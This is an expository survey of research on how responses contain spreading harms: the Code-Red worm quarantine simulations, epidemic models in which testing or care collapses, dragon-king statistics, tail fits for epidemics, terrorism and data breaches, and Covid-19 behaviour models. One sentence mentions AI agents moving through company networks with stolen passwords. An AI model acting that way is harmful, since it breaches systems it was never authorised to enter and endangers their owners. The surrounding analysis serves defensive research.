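On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines within fourteen hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used this outbreak to study how quickly an automatic defence would have to act. Repair was far too slow, because most infected machines kept the flaw for more than two weeks and thousands still had it after six. They therefore studied containment, in which network equipment blocks the worm's traffic.

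Moore and colleagues simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered at random among the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. Each infected machine probed ten random addresses a second, as Code-Red did, and infected any vulnerable machine it hit. After a set reaction time, the defence began to block traffic in one of two ways. Blacklisting blocked all traffic from machines known to carry the worm, so each newly infected machine could spread it until its own reaction time had passed. Content filtering recognised the worm's code and blocked it everywhere once word of the first detection had gone out. They ran each setting at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95% of the runs stayed below after 24 hours. They preferred this to the average because a few lucky hits early on can make a worm spread much faster.

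Blacklisting held Code-Red to 1% of vulnerable machines if it reacted within 20 minutes. That is about how long an infected machine takes, on average, to find its first victim, since it sends ten probes a second and about one in 12,000 hits a vulnerable machine. If the defence blocks each infected machine sooner, that machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the worm dies out. This is the condition of Fraser and colleagues, with the reaction time in place of the period before symptoms.

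Content filtering allowed two hours to respond, because detecting the worm once protected every machine. But filtering depends on the worm's code staying the same. In the extreme case, a worm rewrites itself for each victim, so every copy needs a new signature and filtering works no better than blacklisting. An attacker who wrote such a worm could cut the time available from two hours to 20 minutes.

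The faster a worm spreads, the less time there is to respond, roughly in proportion. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to react within three minutes to keep infections below 10%, and filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to react within about two minutes. Moore and colleagues also cite proposals for worms that carry a list of targets instead of guessing at random. By rough estimates, these could infect as many machines as Code-Red did within minutes.

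All these figures assume that the whole internet takes part in the defence. To test partial defences, Moore and colleagues mapped 338,652 machines that Code-Red had infected onto the 2001 structure of the internet and let only some networks filter. With a two-hour reaction time and filters around the customer networks in 75% of the internet's member systems, a worm as slow as Code-Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected internet providers instead filtered all the traffic crossing their networks, the worm infected less than 5%, because most traffic passes through large providers.

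The 100 largest internet providers could not contain a worm that sent 100 probes a second. Even when the providers reacted in less than a second, the worm infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines. Their filters covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but the worm sent so many probes that enough got through on the remaining 0.3% to keep it spreading. Once a worm is fast enough, closing gaps in the defence matters more than reacting sooner.

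The exact times apply to a worm that guesses addresses at random on the internet of 2001. An intruder who moves through a company's network with stolen passwords, as some AI agents now do, spreads differently. But to stop any attack that copies itself, defenders have to cut off each compromised machine before it compromises, on average, one more.

### When the response weakens as damage grows

The discussion so far assumes that the response works equally well however large the outbreak is. In practice, it may weaken in large outbreaks, when people need it most, because tests run out, nurses fall ill or the public stops following the rules.

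In *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic among ten million people with no more than 1,000 tests a day. Health workers isolated people with strong symptoms and tested their regular contacts. Without testing, the size of the epidemic grew gradually as R0 rose above 1. With testing, the disease died out if R0 was below about 2.5, but just above that value about half the population caught it.

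The jump came from the limit on tests. When R0 was slightly too high, infections at first grew slowly, because testing held R just above 1. Once there were more than 1,000 suspected cases a day, some infected people had to wait for a test and spread the disease while they waited. This raised R and created still more suspected cases. Growth became faster than exponential, meaning that the doubling time got shorter. Scarselli and colleagues found the same jump with ten times as many tests and in several kinds of social network.

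Contact tracing has a similar limit. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, modelled a country like Germany in which 4,000 infected travellers arrive, most of them within a week. The outbreak came back under control if tracers could handle 718 new cases a day, but control was lost permanently if they could handle only 470. A small relaxation can have the same result much later. When undetected cases began to infect 2 people each instead of 1.8, case numbers rose slowly for about 100 days, then steeply once they overwhelmed the tracers.

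*Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* (Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues, 2015) models an epidemic in which care depends on resources that only healthy people produce. Each healthy person contributes one unit a day, and each recovery takes c units. At the level where infections would otherwise settle, care can continue only if c is at most 1/(q(R0 − 1)), where q is the share of sick people who recover each day with full care. With an R0 of 2 and a q of one tenth, half the population is ill at any time, and care breaks down if a recovery takes more than ten days of one healthy person's contribution. Sick people then stay infectious for longer, fewer healthy people remain to supply care, and eventually everyone is ill. The model has no immunity, no outside help and, in its main version, no recovery without treatment, so this outcome is not a forecast. But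 real epidemics can also spread further by reducing the supply of care. Böttcher and colleagues mention the many nurses and doctors who caught Ebola in West Africa, where there were too few of them to begin with.

Lost trust can do similar damage, because isolation works only if people comply. With an R0 of 3 and a θ of 10%, Fraser and colleagues' formula gives an R of 0.98 if isolation prevents 75% of transmission after symptoms, but 1.11 if it prevents 70%, so a small drop in cooperation can turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. But fear of a deadly disease encourages people to comply, so trust has to fall a long way before its loss outweighs that fear.

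Overwhelmed hospitals mainly affect the share of infected people who die. French, Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe American hospitals so short of beds, staff and supplies that they stopped aiming for the best outcome for each patient and tried to meet the most urgent needs of many. There is fairly broad evidence that such strain costs lives:

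- In Canada, *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* reports that deaths among Covid-19 patients rose as hospitals filled up, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.80. Deaths from five other conditions did not rise.
- In France, *The impact of hospital saturation on non-COVID-19 hospital mortality during the pandemic* covers 2.26 million patients with other acute illnesses. Their odds of dying were already about 5% higher in hospitals where Covid-19 patients took up just 5% to 15% of beds.
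- In Israel, *Census-Dependent Mortality of Ventilated Patients With COVID-19* reports that the daily death rate among patients on ventilators rose with the number of people on ventilators.

Not every study links strain on intensive care to higher mortality. In *The impact of intensive care strain on patients' outcomes*, an international comparison of intensive care units, measures of strain did not help explain differences in mortality during the 2021 surge. Changes in who gets admitted also make death rates harder to interpret, as *COVID-19 Admission Rates and Changes in Care Quality in US Hospitals* points out. If only the sickest people get a bed during a surge, the death rate among patients rises even if care is just as good.

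The measured effects are also modest. If 20% of patients die in normal times, an odds ratio of 1.80 raises this to 31%. That is a serious increase in deaths, but much smaller than the tenfold reductions in infections that Sumner expected from fear and policy. But these hospitals were strained and still working, so the studies don't show what happens when care collapses altogether.

### Dragon kings

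If the response breaks down above a certain size, the largest events become more common than the trend among smaller ones predicts. In the earlier example of repeated doublings, with a 39% chance of stopping an epidemic in each one, 3.8% of epidemics that kill a million people go on to kill 100 million. If that chance falls to 10% once deaths pass ten million, because hospitals and tracing have failed, about 14% reach 100 million. If fear instead raises the chance to 80% at that point, only about 0.1% do.

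Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, coined the term "dragon kings" for extreme events that are too large to fit the power law that smaller events follow and that have a different cause. This is usually a positive feedback that smaller events do not fully trigger. For example, Paris is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government. Similarly, a material under stress releases far more energy when it breaks than in any of the small cracks before it.

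Stock market crashes are his main example. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years, or on one trading day in a thousand. If daily losses were independent, three such days in a row would happen about once in four million years. Crashes of that size have occurred many times in recent decades because one large loss makes the next more likely. The same applies to a society's defences. A very large epidemic strains hospitals, supply lines and public trust at once, so they are much more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

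Dragon kings and truncation are opposite departures from a power law, so in principle we could count the largest events to see whether there are too many or too few. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, describe a test for both that fits a power law to the smaller events and checks whether the largest ones are consistent with it. But they also cite research showing that it is often hard to tell a pure power law from one that tapers off, even in large datasets, because the two differ only at the largest sizes, where there are few events.

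The answer can also depend on which events the power law is fitted to. In a study of insurance losses from catastrophes that Sornette and Ouillon review, the two largest losses stood out as dragon kings when the researchers fitted all the data, but nothing stood out when they fitted only the largest losses. Sornette and Ouillon favour fitting all the data, at least for stock market losses, where they see two groups with different causes. But a bad fit to the small events could produce the same pattern.

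Tracking a single large event may be more informative. If the response strengthens with damage, the doubling time should lengthen as deaths mount, and the infection fatality rate should hold steady or fall. If the response is breaking down, the doubling time should shorten and a growing share of patients should die. Scarselli and colleagues found a sign of breakdown in Italy's second wave of Covid-19, when cases grew faster than exponentially while the share of positive tests rose. If more testing had caused the jump in cases, that share would normally have fallen. But a more contagious variant or colder weather could also speed up growth, so the finding only suggests that the response was breaking down.

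*Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs* compares fixed rules for controlling outbreaks with rules that decision-makers adjust during the outbreak, taking into account the time they need to decide. Among outbreaks that spread beyond one site, the strategies differed only in the largest 2.5%, which were much larger under adjustable rules. Averages over many outbreaks can easily miss this difference.

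The same record can show both departures from a power law. Sornette and Ouillon describe a study of rainfall in which the largest events were rarer than a power law predicts, because the atmosphere can hold only so much water. But hurricanes, which draw heat and moisture from the sea and can last for weeks, made the very largest events much more common than they would have been with ordinary rain alone. Epidemics could follow the same pattern, with most ending sooner because people become frightened and a few growing large enough to overwhelm the response.

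## What the statistics of past epidemics and attacks show

If societies respond more strongly to larger disasters, and the response works, there should be fewer very large disasters than we would expect from the number of smaller ones. Researchers have studied the sizes of epidemics, terrorist attacks and data thefts, mostly to estimate how heavy the tails of the size distributions are. Their estimates differ a lot, partly for reasons unrelated to how societies respond.

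### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb first checked whether the mean death toll of epidemics is finite, using their list of 72 epidemics since 429 BC. If it is, the largest epidemic's share of all deaths should shrink as the list grows. They found no such decline. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of the deaths on the list.

Cirillo and Taleb then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which approaches a power law at large sizes, to the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62, which is low enough to imply an infinite mean. (They report its inverse, 1.62.) The estimate is rough because there are so few epidemics, and two standard errors either way give a range from 0.38 to 1.7. They accept that more data might raise the exponent above 1, but they think the other evidence suggests an infinite mean.

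The list contains about as many very large epidemics as the fitted curve implies. Of the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, 18 killed at least a million, 6 at least ten million and 1 at least 100 million. The curve implies about 16, 5 and 1.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) fitted two other curves to the same list. A pure power law was acceptable only for the 43 epidemics above about 33,000 deaths, and its exponent of 0.34 means an even heavier tail. A log-normal, which behaves like a power law whose exponent slowly rises with size, fitted all 72 epidemics well. Under the log-normal, an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people has a 60% chance of killing at least 100,000. The chance of a further tenfold increase falls to 33% for an epidemic that has reached a million deaths and 16% for one that has reached 100 million. Under the power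 law, that chance is 45% at every size.

The death tolls of past epidemics look more like a log-normal distribution than a power law. If they followed a power law, its exponent should stay roughly the same when smaller epidemics are left out. When Corral left out epidemics with fewer than about 360,000 deaths, the exponent rose from 0.34 to 0.45, and it passed 1 at the highest cut-offs, where few epidemics remain.

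For the 21 largest epidemics, however, the log-normal did not fit significantly better than the power law. This result could arise even if the far tail is log-normal. When Corral ran the same test on artificial data drawn from a log-normal, a power law was also good enough for the 23 largest events, on average.

A log-normal counts as truncation, but fear of mass death is unlikely to have caused this bend, because it starts at epidemics of only a few thousand deaths. Gaps in the list probably explain some of it. Only 2 of the 17 epidemics below 10,000 deaths come from the first half of the list, up to 1813, and many small epidemics from earlier centuries must be missing because the compilers found no record of them. Their absence makes the curve too flat at small sizes, so it seems to steepen at larger ones.

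The log-normal has a finite mean, but it also implies very large death tolls. In Corral's fit, an epidemic that has already killed a million people goes on to kill 109 million on average. The 18 epidemics in the list that reached a million deaths killed an average of 21 million.

### The world population as a ceiling

To build the world population into their fit as an upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale on which they measured deaths. They replaced each death toll x with

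z = L − H ln((H − x)/(H − L)),

where L is 1,000, the smallest toll they considered, and H is 7.7 billion. Small tolls hardly change. Half the world population becomes 5.3 billion, 7 billion becomes about 18 billion, and z grows without limit as x approaches H. They fitted the unbounded curve to the stretched tolls and converted the result back, so that no epidemic could exceed H. This gave a finite mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million for the plain average of the list.

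The ceiling makes almost no difference to the exponent. Stretching the scale changes the Black Death's toll from 137.5 million deaths to 138.7 million, less than 1%, and changes every other toll by less. Corral points out that the fit is in practice the same with or without a ceiling.

The mean is another matter, since it depends heavily on epidemics larger than any on record. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, kept the exponent at 0.62 and changed only the way the tail ends:

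| How the tail ends | Mean deaths in epidemics above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Power law with a sharp cut at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Gradual fall-off around 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Gradual fall-off around 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Gradual fall-off around 80 million | 2.7 million |

The lowest of these fits the record badly. With a fall-off around 80 million, the chance that any of 25 such epidemics would be as large as the Black Death would be only about 2%. But we can't tell from the list which of the higher endings is right. Cirillo and Taleb's version, the sharp cut and a power law with no ceiling are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that a list of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of containing one that large.

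Corral also objects to the transformation itself, which moves nearly all the probability that the power law gives to impossible death tolls to the extinction of humanity. With the figures in the table, about one in 700 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would kill almost everyone. Nothing about how diseases spread justifies giving extinction so much probability. Corral expects real epidemics to end well before they reach the whole population, because they don't spread evenly through it, but nobody knows at what size.

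Past epidemics come much closer to the hard limit if we count shares of the population instead of deaths. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Black Death killed 35% of the world's population and the Plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, killed 29%. Those shares of their modern population figure would be 2.7 billion and 2.2 billion people. When Corral repeated the fits with shares, the exponent was 0.35, almost the same as before, and a log-normal again fitted well. So the Black Death came within a factor of three of the hard limit, and there is no clear sign that something stopped past epidemics earlier.

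### Epidemics from 1600 to 1945

Marani and colleagues avoided the ceiling by measuring each epidemic's intensity, which is its average deaths per year as a share of the world population. They chose this because the pace of deaths determines how well hospitals cope. This measure makes slow epidemics look much smaller. The third plague pandemic killed about 18.5 million people, by Cirillo and Taleb's figures, but it lasted from 1855 to 1960, so its intensity was only about a fortieth of the 1918 influenza's. A response that doubles an epidemic's length also halves its intensity, even if it saves nobody.

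Their list for 1600 to 1945 contains 395 epidemics. They had both deaths and durations for 182 of them. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and they knew only the dates of the remaining 105, which they assumed were small. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to epidemics with an intensity of at least one death per million people per year, which would be about 8,000 deaths a year today. The distribution matched the record closely over nearly four orders of magnitude and became a power law with a tail exponent of 0.71 at high intensities. The result held when they randomly changed every intensity by up to 50%.

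They excluded epidemics that were still active, such as AIDS and Covid-19, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They also left out everything after 1945, because it was often hard to establish what had ended later epidemics. They wanted to describe how diseases behave when medicine doesn't interfere, and the exclusions make sense for that purpose, but they remove the epidemics in which a rapid vaccine or drug programme could have kept the death toll from becoming extreme. The exponent of 0.71 comes from a time when people could flee, isolate the sick and close ports, but could seldom cure or vaccinate anyone.

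Epidemics can also become less of a threat by becoming rarer, even if the tail gets no thinner. Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of intensities stayed the same over the centuries, but they let the number of epidemics per year vary, and it varied ninefold. At the rate around 1918, the world could expect an epidemic at least as intense as that year's influenza once in 91 years, compared with once in 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019. Under their assumption, the whole improvement comes from fewer epidemics, and each new one is as likely as before to become extreme.

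They then asked how unusual Covid-19 was. By the middle of 2021 it was killing about 2.5 million people a year, or 0.33 per thousand people worldwide. At the recent rate of epidemics, they expect one at least this intense every 59 years. When they multiplied the deaths by eight to represent unchecked spread, the intensity rose to 2.63 deaths per thousand people a year, and the expected interval rose to 209 years.

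The right interval depends on how much people limited past epidemics. If flight and quarantine did nothing between 1600 and 1945, the record shows unchecked epidemics, and the fair comparison is with an unchecked Covid-19, which would be a 209-year event. If people in those centuries also cut deaths eightfold, the fair comparison is with Covid-19's actual deaths, which gives an interval of 59 years. The right interval is probably between the two.

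Both intervals are also based on reported deaths. The WHO's later estimate of excess deaths implies about twice the intensity that Marani and colleagues used for Covid-19, so an epidemic of that higher intensity would occur less often than once every 59 years.

### Where a limit is close enough to see

Epidemics come near a limit on small islands, where measles dies out after each epidemic and returns later from outside. For isolated islands in the North Atlantic, *Linear stochastic dynamics with nonlinear fractal properties* gives a tail exponent of about 0.3 for the number of cases per epidemic, so an epidemic ten times as large is half as likely. Such a heavy tail can't extend far on an island with a few tens of thousands of inhabitants, because the virus runs out of people to infect.

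*Predictability in a highly stochastic system* (Caudron, Mahmud and colleagues, 2015) modelled measles epidemics on Bornholm, the Faroe Islands and in four districts of Iceland, using records from 1901 to 1965, before measles vaccination. Once an epidemic had begun, the model could estimate its final size reasonably well from the first cases and the state of the population. So the number of cases on an island has an upper limit, but this limit comes from immunity rather than from any reaction to danger.

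*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* covers the largest disasters, combining wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, eleven of these have killed at least 1% of the world population within a decade, or about two per century. The chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a given share of people is roughly inversely proportional to that share, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1. By this rule, about one catastrophe in the five centuries since 1500 should have killed at least 10%, which is far too few to show whether the exponent changes above 1%.

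At the lower end, catastrophes that killed at least 0.1% happened 0.08 times a year, less than half as often as the rule predicts. Missing records are a likely reason, as they are for small epidemics.

The post also finds that catastrophes have become less common since the 1950s. Nine famines killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century and only one did in the second half, plausibly because food production and storage improved. Epidemics show no comparable decline, with two in the first half, one in the second, and then Covid-19. We can't infer from the drop in the number of famines whether the next large one would stop sooner.

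### Terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of attacks from 1968 to June 2006. The database counts each target, city and day separately, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three events. The largest, in New York, killed 2,749 people. In total, 9,101 attacks killed somebody, with an average toll of about four. The 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.38. Attacks with different kinds of weapons, and in countries at different levels of economic development, also followed power laws, but with different exponents.

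It is easy to check whether the attack in New York was too large for this pattern. The expected number of attacks at least as deadly is

547 × (2,749/12)^−1.38 ≈ 0.3,

which means a chance of about one in four that at least one would happen. Clauset and Woodard made a more careful estimate from 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They took out the attack itself, resampled the rest many times, and fitted several kinds of curve to the tail of each sample. The chance of at least one attack of that size came to between 11% and 35%. It was therefore neither a dragon king nor a sign that very large attacks are rarer than they should be.

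In 2007 Clauset and colleagues rejected a log-normal for these data. But Clauset and Woodard compared curves for the tail alone and found that neither a log-normal nor a stretched exponential fit significantly better or worse than a power law. Both alternatives fall faster than a power law at large sizes, so the shape of the far tail remains uncertain even with data on thousands of attacks.

Terrorist attacks are also a poor test of what a response does once the damage has begun, since most are over within minutes or hours. The authorities' main chance to prevent harm comes earlier, when they can discover the plot. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's explanation of the power law, in which states and terrorists compete over which plans are carried out, and plans for larger attacks are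 less likely to survive.

The arithmetic resembles that of an outbreak that keeps doubling until somebody stops it. If a plot's potential death toll doubles with each month of preparation, and the police stop 60% of the remaining plots each month, then 40% of the plots that reach a given size go on to reach twice that size. This gives a tail exponent of about 1.3. If the police instead stopped 80% each month, the exponent would be about 2.3. The curve would be a perfect power law in both cases. A response can therefore thin the tail a great deal without bending the curve, so a straight line doesn't show that nothing was holding the attacks back.

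Other explanations produce the same straight line. In the 2009 model, terrorist cells merge and break apart until their sizes follow a power law, and the model assumes that the severity of attacks does too. The exponent in that model depends on how cells form. We can't determine which explanation is right from the data on attack severity.

Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues studied this through the timing of fatal attacks in the provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. The gaps between attacks tended to shrink or grow along a power law, and they explained this as a race between insurgents and the forces opposing them. The pattern helps predict how often fatal attacks will happen, but not how many people will die in the worst one.

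### Stolen personal data

The best-known fits for computer attacks cover thefts and losses of personal records. Maillart and Sornette found in 2010 that the number of people affected per incident followed a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.7, and that the exponent was about the same for different types and sizes of organisation.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette did find an upper limit. In their 2016 analysis of data breaches from 2000 to 2015, a power law with a cut-off fitted best. They estimated the largest possible breach at about 200 million records and expected this limit to grow by half within five years. Below the limit, the tail became heavier, as its exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

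The limit was already wrong when it was published. In 2013, intruders had stolen data from all three billion accounts at the internet company Yahoo. In December 2016, Yahoo disclosed a theft from one billion accounts, and it raised the number to three billion the following year. The tail's abrupt cutoff reflected what companies had discovered and disclosed by 2015. Such a limit also depends on how many records one organisation holds, so it can rise quickly as companies grow, whether or not their defences improve.

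### How much the record can settle

The exponents differ so much that it helps to translate them into the chance that an event of a given size turns out to be at least ten times as large:

| Events | Measure of size | Tail exponent | Chance of reaching ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics since 429 BC, fitted by Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths | 0.62 | 24% |
| The same epidemics, fitted by Corral | Deaths | 0.34 | 45% |
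| Epidemics from 1600 to 1945 | Deaths per head per year | 0.71 | 19% |
| Catastrophes since 1500 | Share of humanity killed | about 1 | 10% |
| Measles on islands | Cases | 0.3 | 50% |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.38 | 4% |
| Data breaches, 2010 fit | People affected | 0.7 | 20% |

All the exponents for epidemics are below 1, while the exponent for terrorism is well above 1. A plausible reason is that infections spread and most terrorist attacks don't. If so, the terrorism record is a poor guide to attacks with a contagious pathogen or a computer worm.

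We can also test the form of truncation in the earlier invented example, where larger epidemics shrank by a larger factor and only 3.8% of those that killed a million people went on to kill ten million. Cirillo and Taleb list five epidemics that began after 1900 and killed at least a million people, and Covid-19 is now a sixth. Three of the six killed more than ten million: the 1918 influenza, AIDS and, by the WHO's estimate of excess deaths, Covid-19. If each epidemic had a 3.8% chance of killing that many, three or more would do so in about one in a thousand sets of six. With Marani and colleagues' exponent and no truncation, it would happen in about one in eleven.

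This is evidence against a reaction strong enough to thin the tail of the distribution once deaths reach a few million. But six epidemics are a very small sample, and HIV spread for decades before anyone knew it existed, so people couldn't react to it during that time. We also can't learn much from these six about a reaction that becomes strong only when deaths reach the tens or hundreds of millions. Only three epidemics in the whole list killed more than 50 million people, and two of those happened centuries before anyone knew what caused infectious disease.

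Waiting for more data won't help much. In Corral's curves, about one in 5,000 epidemics that kill at least a thousand people kills a billion. To have an even chance of seeing one, we would need a list of about 3,500 epidemics. The list has grown by about one every two years since 2000, so that would take about 7,000 years.

The death tolls are also uncertain, especially the largest. Cirillo and Taleb's sources put the 1918 influenza at 17 million to 100 million deaths and the Black Death at 75 million to 200 million. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by changing each toll at random by up to 20%, which is much less than these ranges. They list the 1875 measles epidemic in Fiji with 40,000 deaths. *The physics of large-scale food crises* (2018) notes that Western visitors estimated both the toll and the population before the epidemic. Their population estimates ranged from 100,000 to 300,000.

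Such errors matter less if they are similar for all events. If chroniclers had doubled every toll, the exponent would be the same. But if they exaggerated the great plagues more than the minor ones, the real tail is thinner than the fitted one. Missing epidemics have a similar effect, because small ones are more likely to be missing. Cirillo and Taleb also dropped up to seven epidemics at random and got much the same exponent. Corral points out that this can't correct for a list that was biased from the start. In a single source, Corral found ten Spanish epidemics between 1283 and 1800 that each killed more than 10,000 people, and none of them is on the list.

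The most basic difficulty is that the tolls already include the effects of people's reactions, and for most of the old epidemics nobody can now work out how many would have died without those reactions. The lists also mix societies that responded in very different ways, from medieval towns to modern states with vaccines. If responses to the largest epidemics have become much better in the past century, a curve fitted to 2,500 years of data would hardly show it, and the past century has too few large epidemics to fit a separate curve. To find out whether people react more strongly to greater danger, we have to study single epidemics and compare what people did from week to week as deaths rose and fell.

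## What Covid-19 showed about people cutting their contacts

Covid-19 left a more detailed record of what people did from week to week than any earlier epidemic. In 2020, location data from mobile phones showed where millions of people went, and health authorities counted deaths county by county. Researchers could therefore compare the danger people faced with how much they stayed away from each other.

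### Fear and legal orders

Visits to American shops, restaurants and other consumer businesses fell 60% between the start of March 2020 and the week of 12 April. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, measured this using data on visits to 2.25 million businesses from almost 45 million phones, about a tenth of all devices in the country. They wanted to know how much of the fall came from stay-at-home orders and how much from people's own choices.

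Visits to businesses had dropped a long way before most stay-at-home orders began, and authorities issued the orders when the virus was spreading, which would have frightened people anyway. A simple comparison of places and weeks with and without an order suggests that orders cut visits by about half, but that figure probably includes some of the effect of fear. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, the area within which people travel to work, but on opposite sides of a county or state border. For example, Illinois ordered people to stay at home on 20 March, while Wisconsin waited until the following week. Moline, Illinois, and Davenport, Iowa, are neighbouring towns in one urban area, but only Moline ever had an order.

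Visits fell only slightly more on the side of the border with an order. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute about 7 points of the 60-percentage-point fall in visits to the orders. Their estimate was nearly the same whether they used borders where one side never had an order or places where the orders started at different times. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

Other patterns in the data suggest that fear kept customers away. At the low point in April, the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry had lost more than 70% of their visits, compared with about 45% for the quietest fifth, which suggests that customers chose places where they would meet fewer people. Visits also fell more in counties with more deaths.

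Economists measure how strongly people react to a disease by the prevalence elasticity, the percentage change in protective behaviour when the disease becomes 1% more common. It looks small when measured by local deaths. A county with ten times as many deaths as its neighbour in the same commuting zone had only about 7% fewer visits. But this comparison leaves out people's reactions to national news and to deaths in the next county.

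The comparison also leaves out everything else that the two sides of a border had in common. If the order in Illinois convinced people in Iowa that the danger was real, visits fell on both sides, and the comparison doesn't count that shared fall as an effect of the order. It also leaves out the effects of national advice and of employers who sent their staff home across the whole area. The 7 points therefore measure what an order added locally in a country that was already alarmed. We can't infer from them what would have happened if no American government had ordered anything.

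Other studies of the American economy disagree about how much state policies contributed to job losses. Goolsbee and Syverson cite one that attributes 60% of the fall in employment to state distancing policies, although it couldn't rule out that the fall began before the policies did. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* describes another that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and those that hadn't.

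People can be very cautious by choice and still not be cautious enough. Syverson told Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, that people take care only until the inconvenience equals the reduction in their own risk, without fully counting the harm of infecting others. He therefore saw a sound economic argument for restricting contact more than people would choose to themselves.

### From fewer contacts to fewer infections

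Visits to shops are only a rough guide to infections, which also happen at home and at work. In *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025) used deaths to look for signs that people reacted to the epidemic. For 30 American locations in the first wave, from March to July 2020, they fitted one model with constant transmission and three in which transmission falls as deaths rise. Each of those three fitted better than the constant-transmission model in at least 28 of the 30 locations. The version they prepared for publication in 2026 covers 20 locations, with the same result in at least 18.

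The model without a reaction made two errors. It gave a lower R0 than the other models in every location, yet it predicted more infections in total. Without a reaction, only immunity can end a wave, so the model can fit a curve that flattens early only with a virus that spreads slowly and infects many people before it stops. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) reports a similar error for Miami and Montréal, where models without a reaction put the reproduction number at a constant 1.1 to 1.2. Models that included a reaction estimated that transmission in the first wave fell by almost 70% within six weeks in Miami and by around 50% within eight weeks in Montréal. If R0 is 3, a 67% fall in transmission brings R down to 1.

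These fits can't separate the effect of fear from that of legal orders, since both reduce transmission, but they make it unlikely that immunity ended the first wave. *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson and Kissler, 2024) reports that R fell to about 1 early on in all fifty states and stayed close to 1 throughout 2020. Yet blood surveys suggest that only 11.5% of Americans had caught the virus by December. If immunity was spread evenly, that much immunity would have lowered an R0 of 3 only to about 2.7.

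### What the delay was worth

The economist Andrew Atkeson built a model to estimate how many lives the reaction saved. In Atkeson (2021), in *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, transmission depends on daily deaths, d, as a share of the population. The reaction multiplies transmission by

exp(−κd),

where κ (kappa) measures how strongly people and governments respond. Atkeson set it at 250,000 for most of 2020. In a country of 330 million, 1,000 deaths a day then cut transmission by about 53%. While nearly everyone is susceptible, R equals 1 when

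d = ln(R0)/κ,

which for an R0 of 3 means about 1,450 deaths a day.

Atkeson added seasons, a more contagious variant and a delay of about a month between serious illness and a reported death. The model then followed the actual course of American deaths closely for a year, and Atkeson used it to compare several scenarios:

| Scenario | Total US deaths |
|---|---|
| No reaction, no vaccine | 1.5 million |
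| Reaction, no vaccine | 1.27 million |
| Reaction and extra measures for two years, no vaccine | 1.27 million |
| Reaction, vaccination from January 2021 | 672,000 |
| Reaction, extra measures and vaccination | 292,000 |

If people don't cut their contacts in response to the epidemic, deaths peak at more than 30,000 a day and the epidemic ends within six to nine months. If they do, daily deaths stay below 10,000, but the epidemic lasts two and a half years and kills only 15% fewer people. Fewer people die because the epidemic avoids the overshoot, meaning the infections beyond the level needed for herd immunity. Everyone else who would have caught the disease still catches it, but later.

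The extra measures represent masks, distancing, testing and tracing, which together halve transmission at any given level of other precautions. They begin in May 2020 and last two years. Deaths fall sharply in the first year, but people and governments relax their precautions as deaths fall, and the disease returns when the measures end. Without a vaccine, the measures save almost nobody in the long run. With a vaccine that protects half the population by July 2021, they save 380,000 people, because many more Americans are still uninfected when it arrives. More than 540,000 Americans had already died by late March 2021, according to Brookings' *Behavior and the dynamic of epidemics* (2021), so the best of these outcomes was no longer possible.

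The forecast of 672,000 deaths was also far too low. Atkeson had assumed that vaccines would block infection and that immunity would last, but new variants evaded that immunity. Atkeson and Kissler's later model covers the four years to February 2024 and gives 1.18 million deaths, close to the recorded toll. Without vaccines, the model gives 1.98 million deaths, so by its estimate vaccines saved about 800,000 lives. If vaccines had arrived when they did but nobody had changed their behaviour before then, the modelled toll would have been 3.35 million.

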